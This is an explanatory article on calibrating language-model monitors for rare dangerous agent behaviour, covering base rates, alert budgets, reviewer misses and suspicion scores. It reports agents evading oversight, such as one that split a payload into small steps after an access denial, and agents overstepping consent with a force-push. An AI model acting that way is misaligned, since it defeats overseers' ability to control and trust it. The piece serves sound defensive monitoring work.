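# Calibrating LLM-based monitors for very rare dangerous events

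## What these monitors do and why rarity changes the arithmetic

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on a large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies use LLMs to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, act as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, opening files and calling other programs. Some of this use is dangerous. A user may want help with a cyberattack, or an agent may leak confidential data or sabotage the code it should be repairing. Staff cannot read millions of conversations a day, so companies use monitors, which are models or classifiers that read an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity and score how likely a dangerous event is.

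These events may occur only once in thousands or millions of interactions, but heavy use can still produce many of them. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million probability per task. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of producing it, while a service that handles a million tasks a day would produce one a day on average. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that LLMs in general are now used so much that behaviour testers would almost never observe will occur regularly after release.

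### What a monitor reads and returns

Misuse monitors check what users ask for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting prompts that ask Gemini for help with a cyberattack. One method gives the prompt to a second language model with instructions for judging it. Another method, which needs less computation, uses an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity Gemini already generates while processing the prompt. The probe outputs a score, and the company can intervene if the score is high enough. Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests from people who defend computer networks, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions, which are even more common.

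A monitor of agents has more to read. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) gives the monitor a task and the agent's solution or trajectory (the record of its steps), and the monitor judges whether it contains misbehaviour. OpenAI runs a similar monitor on its internal coding agents, as described in Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). The March 2026 version used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it returned a category and a severity level, and people reviewed the suspicious cases. One agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried to get round it by building a payload in small pieces, so that no single step looked wrong. A monitor that reads one command at a time could easily miss that.

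An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or e-mail that it reads. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) test monitors for this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. One of them, AlignmentCheck, gives a language model the original request and the steps taken so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's.

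Some of these monitors return a numeric score, while others return a severity level or a yes-or-no answer. The same arithmetic applies to all of them, since a yes-or-no answer amounts to a score with a cut-off already applied.

### The basic terms

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous, and gives each one of three scores. These are invented counts:

| Score | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | Share dangerous |
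|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 570 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9,190 | 0.1% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The **score** is the number the monitor assigns to a case. A higher score means the case is more suspicious, but the score need not be a probability. The **threshold** is the score above which the monitor flags a case. The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, here 1%.

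With the threshold at 0.7, the monitor flags the 200 cases in the top row. Its **recall**, the share of dangerous cases that it flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its **false-positive rate**, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 140 out of 9,900, or 1.4%. Its **precision**, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 90%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 7.2% and reduces precision to 11%.

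**Discrimination** is how well the scores rank dangerous cases above harmless ones, regardless of their numerical values. This monitor discriminates well, with an AUROC of 0.93 if ties count as half. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds as the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one. **Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If this monitor's scores are read as probabilities, it is poorly calibrated, because only 30 of every 100 cases scored 0.9 are dangerous, instead of 90. Relabelling the three scores as 0.3, 0.05 and 0.001 would fix the calibration almost perfectly without changing the ranking.

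### Precision from Bayes' rule

Recall uses only the dangerous column of the table and the false-positive rate only the harmless one, so neither depends on how the two columns compare in size. Precision mixes them. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Of all cases, a share $r\pi$ is dangerous and flagged, and a share $f(1-\pi)$ is harmless and flagged. Precision is the dangerous part of that total:

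$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given danger into the probability of danger given a flag. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors meant to predict harmful behaviour, uses the formula to recalculate precision at the base rate an operator expects rather than the base rate in the test data.

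The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds, the ratio of a probability to its complement. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Dividing the probability that a flagged case is dangerous by the probability that it is harmless cancels the denominator and leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flagged})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{flagged})}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r}{f}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

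The **likelihood ratio** is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among dangerous cases than among harmless ones. It applies to a single score as well as to a flag. In the table, 60% of dangerous cases score 0.9 and 1.4% of harmless ones do, a ratio of about 42. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 42 gives odds of about 3 to 7, or the 30% probability in the top row.

In this form, the monitor determines one factor and the traffic determines the other. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of language models that check citations for fabricated references, GPT-5.1 reached a precision of 4.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.3% at a base rate of 2%, although Gemini caught fewer of the fabrications. These precisions imply likelihood ratios of about 2 and 5. Gemini's flags would still be more likely to be correct than GPT-5.1's at any other base rate, as long as both models kept the same error rates.

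### A million tasks a day

A company's agents might perform a million tasks a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would look excellent on most tests. Each day, it would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous tasks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers would receive 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real, for a precision of about 0.9%.

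Raising recall barely improves precision. A monitor that caught all 100 dangerous tasks would still have a precision of only 1.0%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%. For half of all alerts to be real, the likelihood ratio must be 9,999, because the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. At 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of $0.9 / 9{,}999$, or about 0.009%, which is one false alert in roughly 11,000 harmless tasks.

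The same monitor, with its recall and false-positive rate held fixed, looks very different as the base rate falls:

| Base rate | Precision at 90% recall and 1% false positives | False-positive rate needed for a precision of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test) | 98.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
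| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.00009% |

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The monitor in the example is right on 99.0% of tasks, while a monitor that never flags anything is right on 99.99%.

The alerts are still useful. A flag raises the chance that a task is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, and 10,000 flagged tasks are far easier to search than a million unsorted ones. But 10,000 is still too many for people to review directly, so OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several automated layers before the human response.

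### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made the same point about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. It starts with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

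Axelsson then imagines a computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It writes a million log records a day, which he groups into 100,000 events of ten records each. Two of those events are intrusions, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real, a precision of 67%. Lowering its recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising its false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces precision to about 2%, with 100 false alarms a day. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited far more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Several of the detectors whose published results he compared had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to what he required.

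The mathematics is certain, but the argument also relies on a less certain assumption about people. Axelsson assumes a single security officer with other duties, who will learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. He found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of power stations, mills and ships, which seemed to indicate that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false. With LLM monitors, the assumption holds for the people who review alerts at the final stage. It applies less to alerts that another model reads first, where a false alarm uses computing power and adds delay but doesn't wear down a person's patience.

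### The same arithmetic in language-model monitors

Published results for LLM monitors rarely cover base rates as low as those of very rare dangerous events. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, reports an LLM judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. Rogue agents make up 8.1% of its test set, a base rate *StepShield* calls realistic, and at that rate about 60% of the judge's alerts are correct. If 1 in 10,000 agents were rogue, only about 1 in 590 of the same judge's alerts would be correct.

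Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of monitors for compromised or misbehaving agents. In test sets that included both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases, and no evaluation varied that share. They then calculated precision at a base rate of 2%, which is still high compared with the base rate in the million-task example. A simple trained classifier with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. AlignmentCheck, running on an openly available model, had a higher AUROC, 0.930, on a different benchmark, but its built-in decision rule still gave a precision of only 9.6%.

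These conversions from one base rate to another assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay constant. The false-positive rate often changes, because it depends on which harmless cases the monitor is run on, so a figure such as "1% false positives" describes a monitor on a particular stream of traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's filters against misuse, reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% on one set of harmless chemistry questions and 26% on another, more specialised set. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues with the attack rate fixed at 2%, changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks moved the classifier's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

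### Why an alert count is not a base rate

According to OpenAI's March 2026 figures, as Tarre reports them, the company's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI provoked bad behaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious conduct such as coherent scheming.

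If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, and a conversation is roughly one trajectory, then at most 1 in 10,000 trajectories raised a moderate alert. Even if every alert were false, the false-positive rate at that level would be at most about 0.01%, close to the rate required for a precision of one half in the million-task example. Very low false-positive rates therefore seem achievable, at least on this kind of traffic.

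The share of trajectories that a monitor flags is $r\pi + f(1-\pi)$, which depends on three unknowns, the share of dangerous trajectories it catches ($r$), the share of all trajectories that are dangerous ($\pi$) and the false-positive rate ($f$). The flagged share therefore can't be read as an estimate of $\pi$. A thousand alerts in 10 million trajectories could mean 1,000 dangerous trajectories, all caught, with no false alerts. They could also mean no dangerous trajectories and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or 5,000 dangerous trajectories of which the monitor caught 500, plus 500 false alerts. Red-teaming makes the count even harder to interpret, because the testers decide how often red-team events occur.

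When events are rare and the false-positive rate is not tiny, the error runs upward. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns the use of LLMs to estimate how much online content breaks a platform's rules, shows that false positives then dominate the measured share and missed cases barely affect it. In the million-task example the monitor flags 1.01% of tasks, about a hundred times the true base rate of 0.01%. In principle an operator can undo the error by solving for the base rate:

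$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{r - f}$$

Estimating the base rate this way requires knowing the false-positive rate very precisely. An operator who believed the false-positive rate was 0.99% when it was really 1% would estimate a base rate of 0.021%, twice the true rate.

A count of zero has the opposite weakness, because OpenAI's monitor would have reported no scheming either if there was none or if it could not detect it. The monitor did flag every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some reassurance, but employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. The models also change, so even a perfectly measured base rate for the five months before March might have been wrong for later agents. By September 2026, according to the Associated Press report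 *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models that acted without authorisation or evaded oversight.

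## Defining the event, the unit of alarm and the review budget

The number of alerts OpenAI's monitor raised at each severity level depended on where the company had drawn the lines between levels. Before tuning a monitor, a company has to draw those lines, define what a single alert refers to, and decide how many alerts its staff can read. These decisions determine the base rate of the target event and the false-positive rate the monitor has to reach.

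### A written definition

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring can detect. Two careful people could disagree about whether a transcript contains any of these, so a usable definition needs more detailed rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such rules for a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before they run. More than twenty block rules cover actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, disabling logging and pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Exceptions allow harmless actions that technically match a rule, such as installing a package the project already lists. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions also list the repositories and services that count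 as the user's own, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

Authorisation produces the hardest cases. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code. The agent then tried a force-push, which overwrites the project's history, and the classifier accepted the user's request as permission.

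Borderline cases also make up most of the high-scoring harmless traffic, because a harmless case usually has to resemble the event to score high. They may be rare in the traffic as a whole, but a threshold that flags one case in several thousand will select many of them. If the definition doesn't settle whether they count as the event, nobody can determine the false-positive rate at that threshold.

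One remedy is to record how hard a case was to judge as well as the verdict. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for overselling success and for monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens monitoring or review without permission. A language model applied a written rubric to each session and recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a "tough call" and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant (blatant and persistent or accompanied by evidence of malicious intent) or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset but in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Zhang's organisation, Transluce. The rubric was the same, so a base rate measured on one stream of traffic can be badly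 wrong for another.

Severity levels need examples too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a scale from 0 to 10 to compare real sessions. A fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate scales let labellers who disagree about a session tell whether they disagree about the harm or about the user's consent.

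### Labelling errors at a low base rate

Labellers will still disagree about some tasks even with a detailed definition, and at these base rates a little disagreement is enough to ruin a test. In the example of a million tasks a day, 100 are dangerous. Suppose a labeller recognises all 100 but also marks 0.1% of the harmless tasks as dangerous. That mislabels about 1,000 harmless tasks, so about 91% of the 1,100 tasks labelled dangerous are harmless.

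Measured against these labels, a perfect monitor would appear to have 9% recall. A monitor that reproduced the labeller's mistakes would appear perfect, although only 9% of its alerts would be real. Errors in the other direction matter much less, because a labeller who overlooks 0.1% of dangerous tasks misses only one every ten days.

A second labeller could reread just the 1,100 marked tasks, which is far less work than rereading the whole million. If the second labeller also had a 0.1% error rate and made errors independently, about one of the 1,000 mistakes would remain. But errors on borderline cases are rarely independent, because two people who read the same vague rule tend to misapply it in the same way. If the second labeller agreed with half the mistakes, 500 would remain, or five for every real event. Rewriting the rule would then help more than adding a third labeller. If labellers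 flag the tough calls, the operator can calculate recall with and without those cases to see how much they affect it.

Labels can also drift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people classified ambiguous items without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder examples in it, an effect psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Labellers who read months of harmless traffic might start to call milder behaviour dangerous. Giving them some old cases again without telling them would show whether their standard had changed.

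### What one alert refers to

The unit of alarm is what one alert refers to. It can be a message, an action, a whole task or an account. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret if the reader doesn't know the unit, because a long task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm.

Suppose the monitor has a probability $p$ of flagging any one harmless action. It stays silent on that action with probability $1-p$. If the actions are independent, it stays silent on all $n$ actions in a task with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

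$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A rate of 0.1% per action therefore becomes 4.9% over 50 actions. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% per tool call for its classifier on real internal traffic, which compounds faster:

| Harmless actions in the task | Tasks with a false alarm, at 0.1% per action | Tasks with a false alarm, at 0.4% per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
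| 50 | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 55.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 98.2% |

The share of sessions that include a denial can't show how many denials were justified. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, the classifier denies something in about 10% of sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". By the formula, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would give a session of 26 harmless calls a 10% chance of a false denial.

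The base rate also depends on the unit. If each task has 50 actions and 1 in 10,000 tasks contains a single dangerous action, the base rate per action is 1 in 500,000. The definition also has to specify what counts as one action. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as a single action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program's contents.

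### When actions depend on each other

An agent's actions usually aren't independent. An agent working on network security may run twenty similar commands, and a monitor that wrongly flags one of them will probably flag several. The average number of false alarms per task is still $np$, or 0.05 in the example with 50 actions. That average is also the share of tasks with an alarm multiplied by the average number of alarms in those tasks, which gives

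$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = \frac{np}{\text{average number of alarms in a task that has any}}$$

If false alarms come in groups of five, only 1% of harmless tasks have a false alarm, instead of 4.9%. The share cannot exceed $np$, which is 5% here, however the actions are related. An operator can therefore set the limit for each action by dividing the false alarm rate it will accept per task by the number of actions. This method, called a Bonferroni correction, is safe but can be much too strict when alarms cluster. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators that reproduce their training data, includes this correction.

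This reasoning assumes that $p$ is the monitor's rate while it is running. The rate can be higher than in calibration if one alarm affects the next, as Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found in *ConfGuard* with a monitor for LLM agents that schedule machine maintenance. The monitor reads overlapping windows of an engine's sensor data and checks a prediction of the engine's remaining life. It compares each new prediction with the last few it accepted for that engine, because remaining life shouldn't rise or fall faster than the engine is used. When it rejects a prediction, it keeps the old ones for comparison, so a single rejection can start a run of rejections.

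Arunkumar and colleagues aimed to send no more than 5% of harmless windows to a person. They first set the threshold from individual windows, treating each as a separate case. With a history of five predictions, the running monitor escalated 14.0% of harmless windows. They then ran the whole monitor on complete engine histories and raised the threshold until the average share of escalated windows met the target. On engines not used to set the threshold, the share fell to 3.4%. With a history of 30 predictions, both methods gave 2.7%, so calibrating by window can also meet the target.

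The result comes from simulated engines, but monitors of coding agents can have the same problem if they keep earlier flags in memory or if a blocked agent tries a similar action again. Calibrating on whole histories also requires more data. For a target rate $\rho$, the method of Arunkumar and colleagues needs at least $1/\rho-1$ harmless histories, which is 19 for 5% and would be 4,999 for 0.02%. Its guarantee covers only the average engine, not the worst one.

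A company that wants to limit the share of harmless tasks that trigger any alarm can calibrate on the highest score in each task. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures by LLM agents, takes this approach. Using only the highest score reduces each task to one number, so dependence between its actions no longer matters, provided that future tasks resemble those in the calibration set.

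### From reviewer capacity to a false-positive rate

Suppose staff can review 200 alerts a day from a million tasks. If nearly all alerts are false, the false-positive rate can be at most $200/1{,}000{,}000$, or 0.02%. Real alerts use up capacity too. With $N$ tasks, capacity for $B$ reviews, recall $r$ and base rate $\pi$, the limit is

$$f \leq \frac{B-r\pi N}{(1-\pi)N}$$

If 100 tasks are dangerous and the monitor catches 90, only 110 reviews remain for false alerts, and the limit on the false-alert rate drops to 0.011% of harmless tasks. If each task has 50 actions, the Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to about one false alert per 450,000 actions. But at the per-task limit, a customer who runs 1,000 harmless tasks would still have about a 10% chance of at least one false alert, if the tasks are independent.

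The threshold should also keep the average number of alerts below the staff's capacity. If staff can review 200 alerts a day, a monitor that averages exactly 200 will exceed their capacity on about half of all days. If alerts are independent, an average of 170 leaves a margin of a little over two standard deviations. The margin needs to be larger if alerts cluster, because a single software update could set off hundreds of similar ones.

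### The cost of a review and the cost of a miss

Capacity limits how many cases staff can review, but it doesn't show whether 200 is a sensible number. For that, the company can compare costs. Let $p$ now be the probability that a particular case is dangerous, $c_{FP}$ the cost of flagging a harmless case and $c_{FN}$ the cost of missing a dangerous one. Flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_{FP}$, and letting the case pass has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when $p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)c_{FP}$, or

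$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a review costs $50 and a miss costs $50,000, the company should flag any case where the probability of the event is above $50/50{,}050$, or about 0.1%. Arunkumar and colleagues use similar costs for machine maintenance, with $45 for half an hour of a planner's time and $50,000 for a missed failure.

At a threshold of 0.1%, a great many alerts can be worth reviewing. The 10,089 daily alerts in the million-task example have an average 0.9% chance of being real, well above that threshold. Reviewing them all would cost about $500,000 and could prevent losses of $4.5 million. On those figures, a company that can review only 200 alerts a day should hire more reviewers.

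If the company can review only 200 cases, it should review the 200 most likely to be dangerous. If the last of these has a 20% chance of being dangerous, the rule implies that the company is acting as if a miss cost only four times as much as a review, or $200.

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, which are hard to get when dangerous cases are scarce, and an estimate of what a miss costs. That cost varies with severity, so each severity level needs its own threshold. If a miss costs $500, a review is justified only when the probability of danger is above 9%, but if it costs $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.001%. The formula also assumes that a review always prevents the loss. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the dangerous cases they see, the threshold in the $50,000 example rises from 0.10% to 0.14%.

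### Alerts that block, pause or only log

The cost of a false alert depends on what the alert does. In Claude Code's auto mode, most alerts block one action. The agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alert usually only causes a retry. Anthropic says this makes the 0.4% rate tolerable, whereas ending the session at every false alert would make long tasks impractical. If a retry costs 50 cents in computing and delay, the cost rule would justify blocking an action with a 0.001% chance of causing a $50,000 loss.

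Pausing for a person is more disruptive. Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no person is available. If errors were independent, the chance of false blocks on any given three consecutive calls would be about 1 in 16 million. Such runs will be more common in practice because a blocked agent often tries something similar. A session of 5,000 harmless calls would average 20 false blocks, which is enough to reach the session limit.

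Some alerts only leave a record or a warning. When auto mode's probe detects possible hostile instructions in a web page, it adds a warning to what the agent reads and lets the agent continue. The March version of OpenAI's monitor read only finished sessions, so it could inform an investigation but couldn't stop a deletion. Logged alerts can use a much lower threshold than alerts that interrupt people, but they shouldn't be counted as protection if no one reads them.

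### How people miss rare targets

The budget so far makes no allowance for reviewers' mistakes, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and test for it by changing only how often targets appear in the images people search. In the best-known experiment, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, volunteers searched simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

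Rarity also affects experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study.

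*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, covers even lower rates, using data from the phone game Airport Scanner. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how rare the particular item was. Reviewers could therefore miss a kind of event they almost never see, even if half the alerts in their queue are real.

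Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they report a target, without reliably changing their ability to tell targets from other items. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because this feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may point to publication bias, and few studies tested rates below 1%. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses in their experiment with 60 people to wandering attention. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

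Researchers have had limited success countering the effect. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that they also increased false alarms. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected if they had the chance. An undo button for reviewers would be a simple way to use that result.

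Planted cases have given mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that mixing in known targets with feedback reduced misses, but mostly for the kind of target the researchers had planted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than screening the images twice. Rewards can also help, though in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* rarity had more influence than reward.

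The closest evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic, which had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so combining the two would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The testers were doing other work, on projects that weren't their own, and didn't know what the study was measuring. Trained reviewers with a queue of alerts should do better, although the study doesn't show by how much.

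The share of dangerous tasks in those reviewers' queue equals the monitor's precision, so the threshold affects how well they search. Suppose they missed dangerous tasks at the rates found in the baggage experiment. A monitor with 90% recall and 0.9% precision would give them a queue close to the 1% condition, where people missed 30%, so the whole system would catch 63% of dangerous tasks. A stricter threshold, with 80% recall and 50% precision, would produce only 160 alerts a day. Reviewers would then miss 7%, and the system would catch 74%. People who spend half an hour on a transcript may behave differently from people who glance at an image, so a company would have to measure its own reviewers' miss rate before relying on this gain.

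## Getting a suspicion score from a language model, and whether to trust it

If a language model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", a company can't set a stricter threshold, because every case the model flags gets the same score. Five methods turn the verdict into a finer score. They differ in cost, in the access to the model they need, and in how well they rank the most suspicious cases, which are the only ones reviewers will see.

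### Asking for a number

The simplest method is stated confidence, in which the operator asks the model for a verdict and a number from 0 to 100 for how sure it is. This works with every model because it requires only the text of the answer.

The number describes confidence in the verdict, so "safe, 95%" means a suspicion of 5%. With $c$ for the stated confidence as a fraction, the suspicion score is

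$$s = \begin{cases} c & \text{if the verdict is unsafe} \\ 1-c & \text{if the verdict is safe} \end{cases}$$

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, compared seven ways of building a score across 25 combinations of model and dataset. With this conversion, stated confidence ranked cases well for the stronger models. Sun and colleagues argue that skipping the conversion is part of why stated confidence has a poor reputation.

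Whole numbers from 0 to 100 are also too coarse to express the probability of a rare event. The smallest score above zero is 1%, a hundred times the base rate in the million-task example. If a monitor gave every task that score, the scores would imply 10,000 dangerous tasks a day instead of 100. Asking for more decimals doesn't help. When Sun and colleagues asked for three, the ranking got worse in all six combinations they tried. In one, the area under the precision-recall curve (precision averaged over all levels of recall) fell from 0.936 to 0.580, while random scores would have reached at least 0.62.

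Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, use even less of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three such models' answers to mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones. They then trained one model with a reward that penalised the gap between its confidence and its correctness. This improved its average calibration but not its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

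This happens because training adjusts the model's tendency to state a value $i$ in proportion to $q_i(u_i - J)$, where $q_i$ is the probability that the model states that value, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward overall. If the model states a value once in 10,000 answers, $q_i$ is 0.0001, so training barely changes that tendency, however well the value would fit. Wang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on examples with confidences spread across the whole scale.

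### Reading token probabilities

An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before it picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. An operator can read the probabilities of the two possible verdicts and calculate

$$s = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe})+P(\text{safe})}$$

If the model assigns 6% to "unsafe", 90% to "safe" and 4% to everything else, the score is $0.06/(0.06 + 0.90)$, or 6.25%. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, first add up the probabilities of all tokens expressing the same verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, write the answer themselves up to the verdict, so that the next token is almost certain to be one of the two labels. Getting the score then takes no more computation than getting the verdict alone.

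The method needs an interface that reveals token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the interfaces that don't. A company that runs the monitor on its own model can still read the probabilities.

Token probabilities can also refine a stated number. Suppose a model rates suspicion from 1 to 10. It assigns 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 9 for one transcript, and 60% to 7 and 40% to 2 for another. The most likely rating is 7 both times, but the expected values are 7.8 and 5.0. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues for using the expected value because taking the most likely rating discards this difference.

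Merdjanovska and colleagues apply the idea to the two digits of a stated percentage:

$$s = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

This is an approximation, because an interface normally returns probabilities for the units digit only after the tens digit the model wrote. If a model gives 90 and 85 equal probability, the true expected value is 87.5, but the formula gives 85 if the model writes 90, and 90 if it writes 85. The formula also assumes two digits, so it would count a "5" written for 5% as 50. The prompt should therefore require "05". This matters for a monitor of rare events because most of its scores should be in single digits.

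### Repeating the question or reading the model's internal state

An operator can also run the monitor $k$ times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and use the share of runs that end in "unsafe":

$$s = \frac{\text{number of runs that end in unsafe}}{k}$$

Asking the model $k$ times needs no special access, but it takes about $k$ times as much compute as asking once and gives at most $k+1$ different scores. With ten repeats, a harmless case that the model calls unsafe 80% of the time has an 11% chance of being called unsafe every time.

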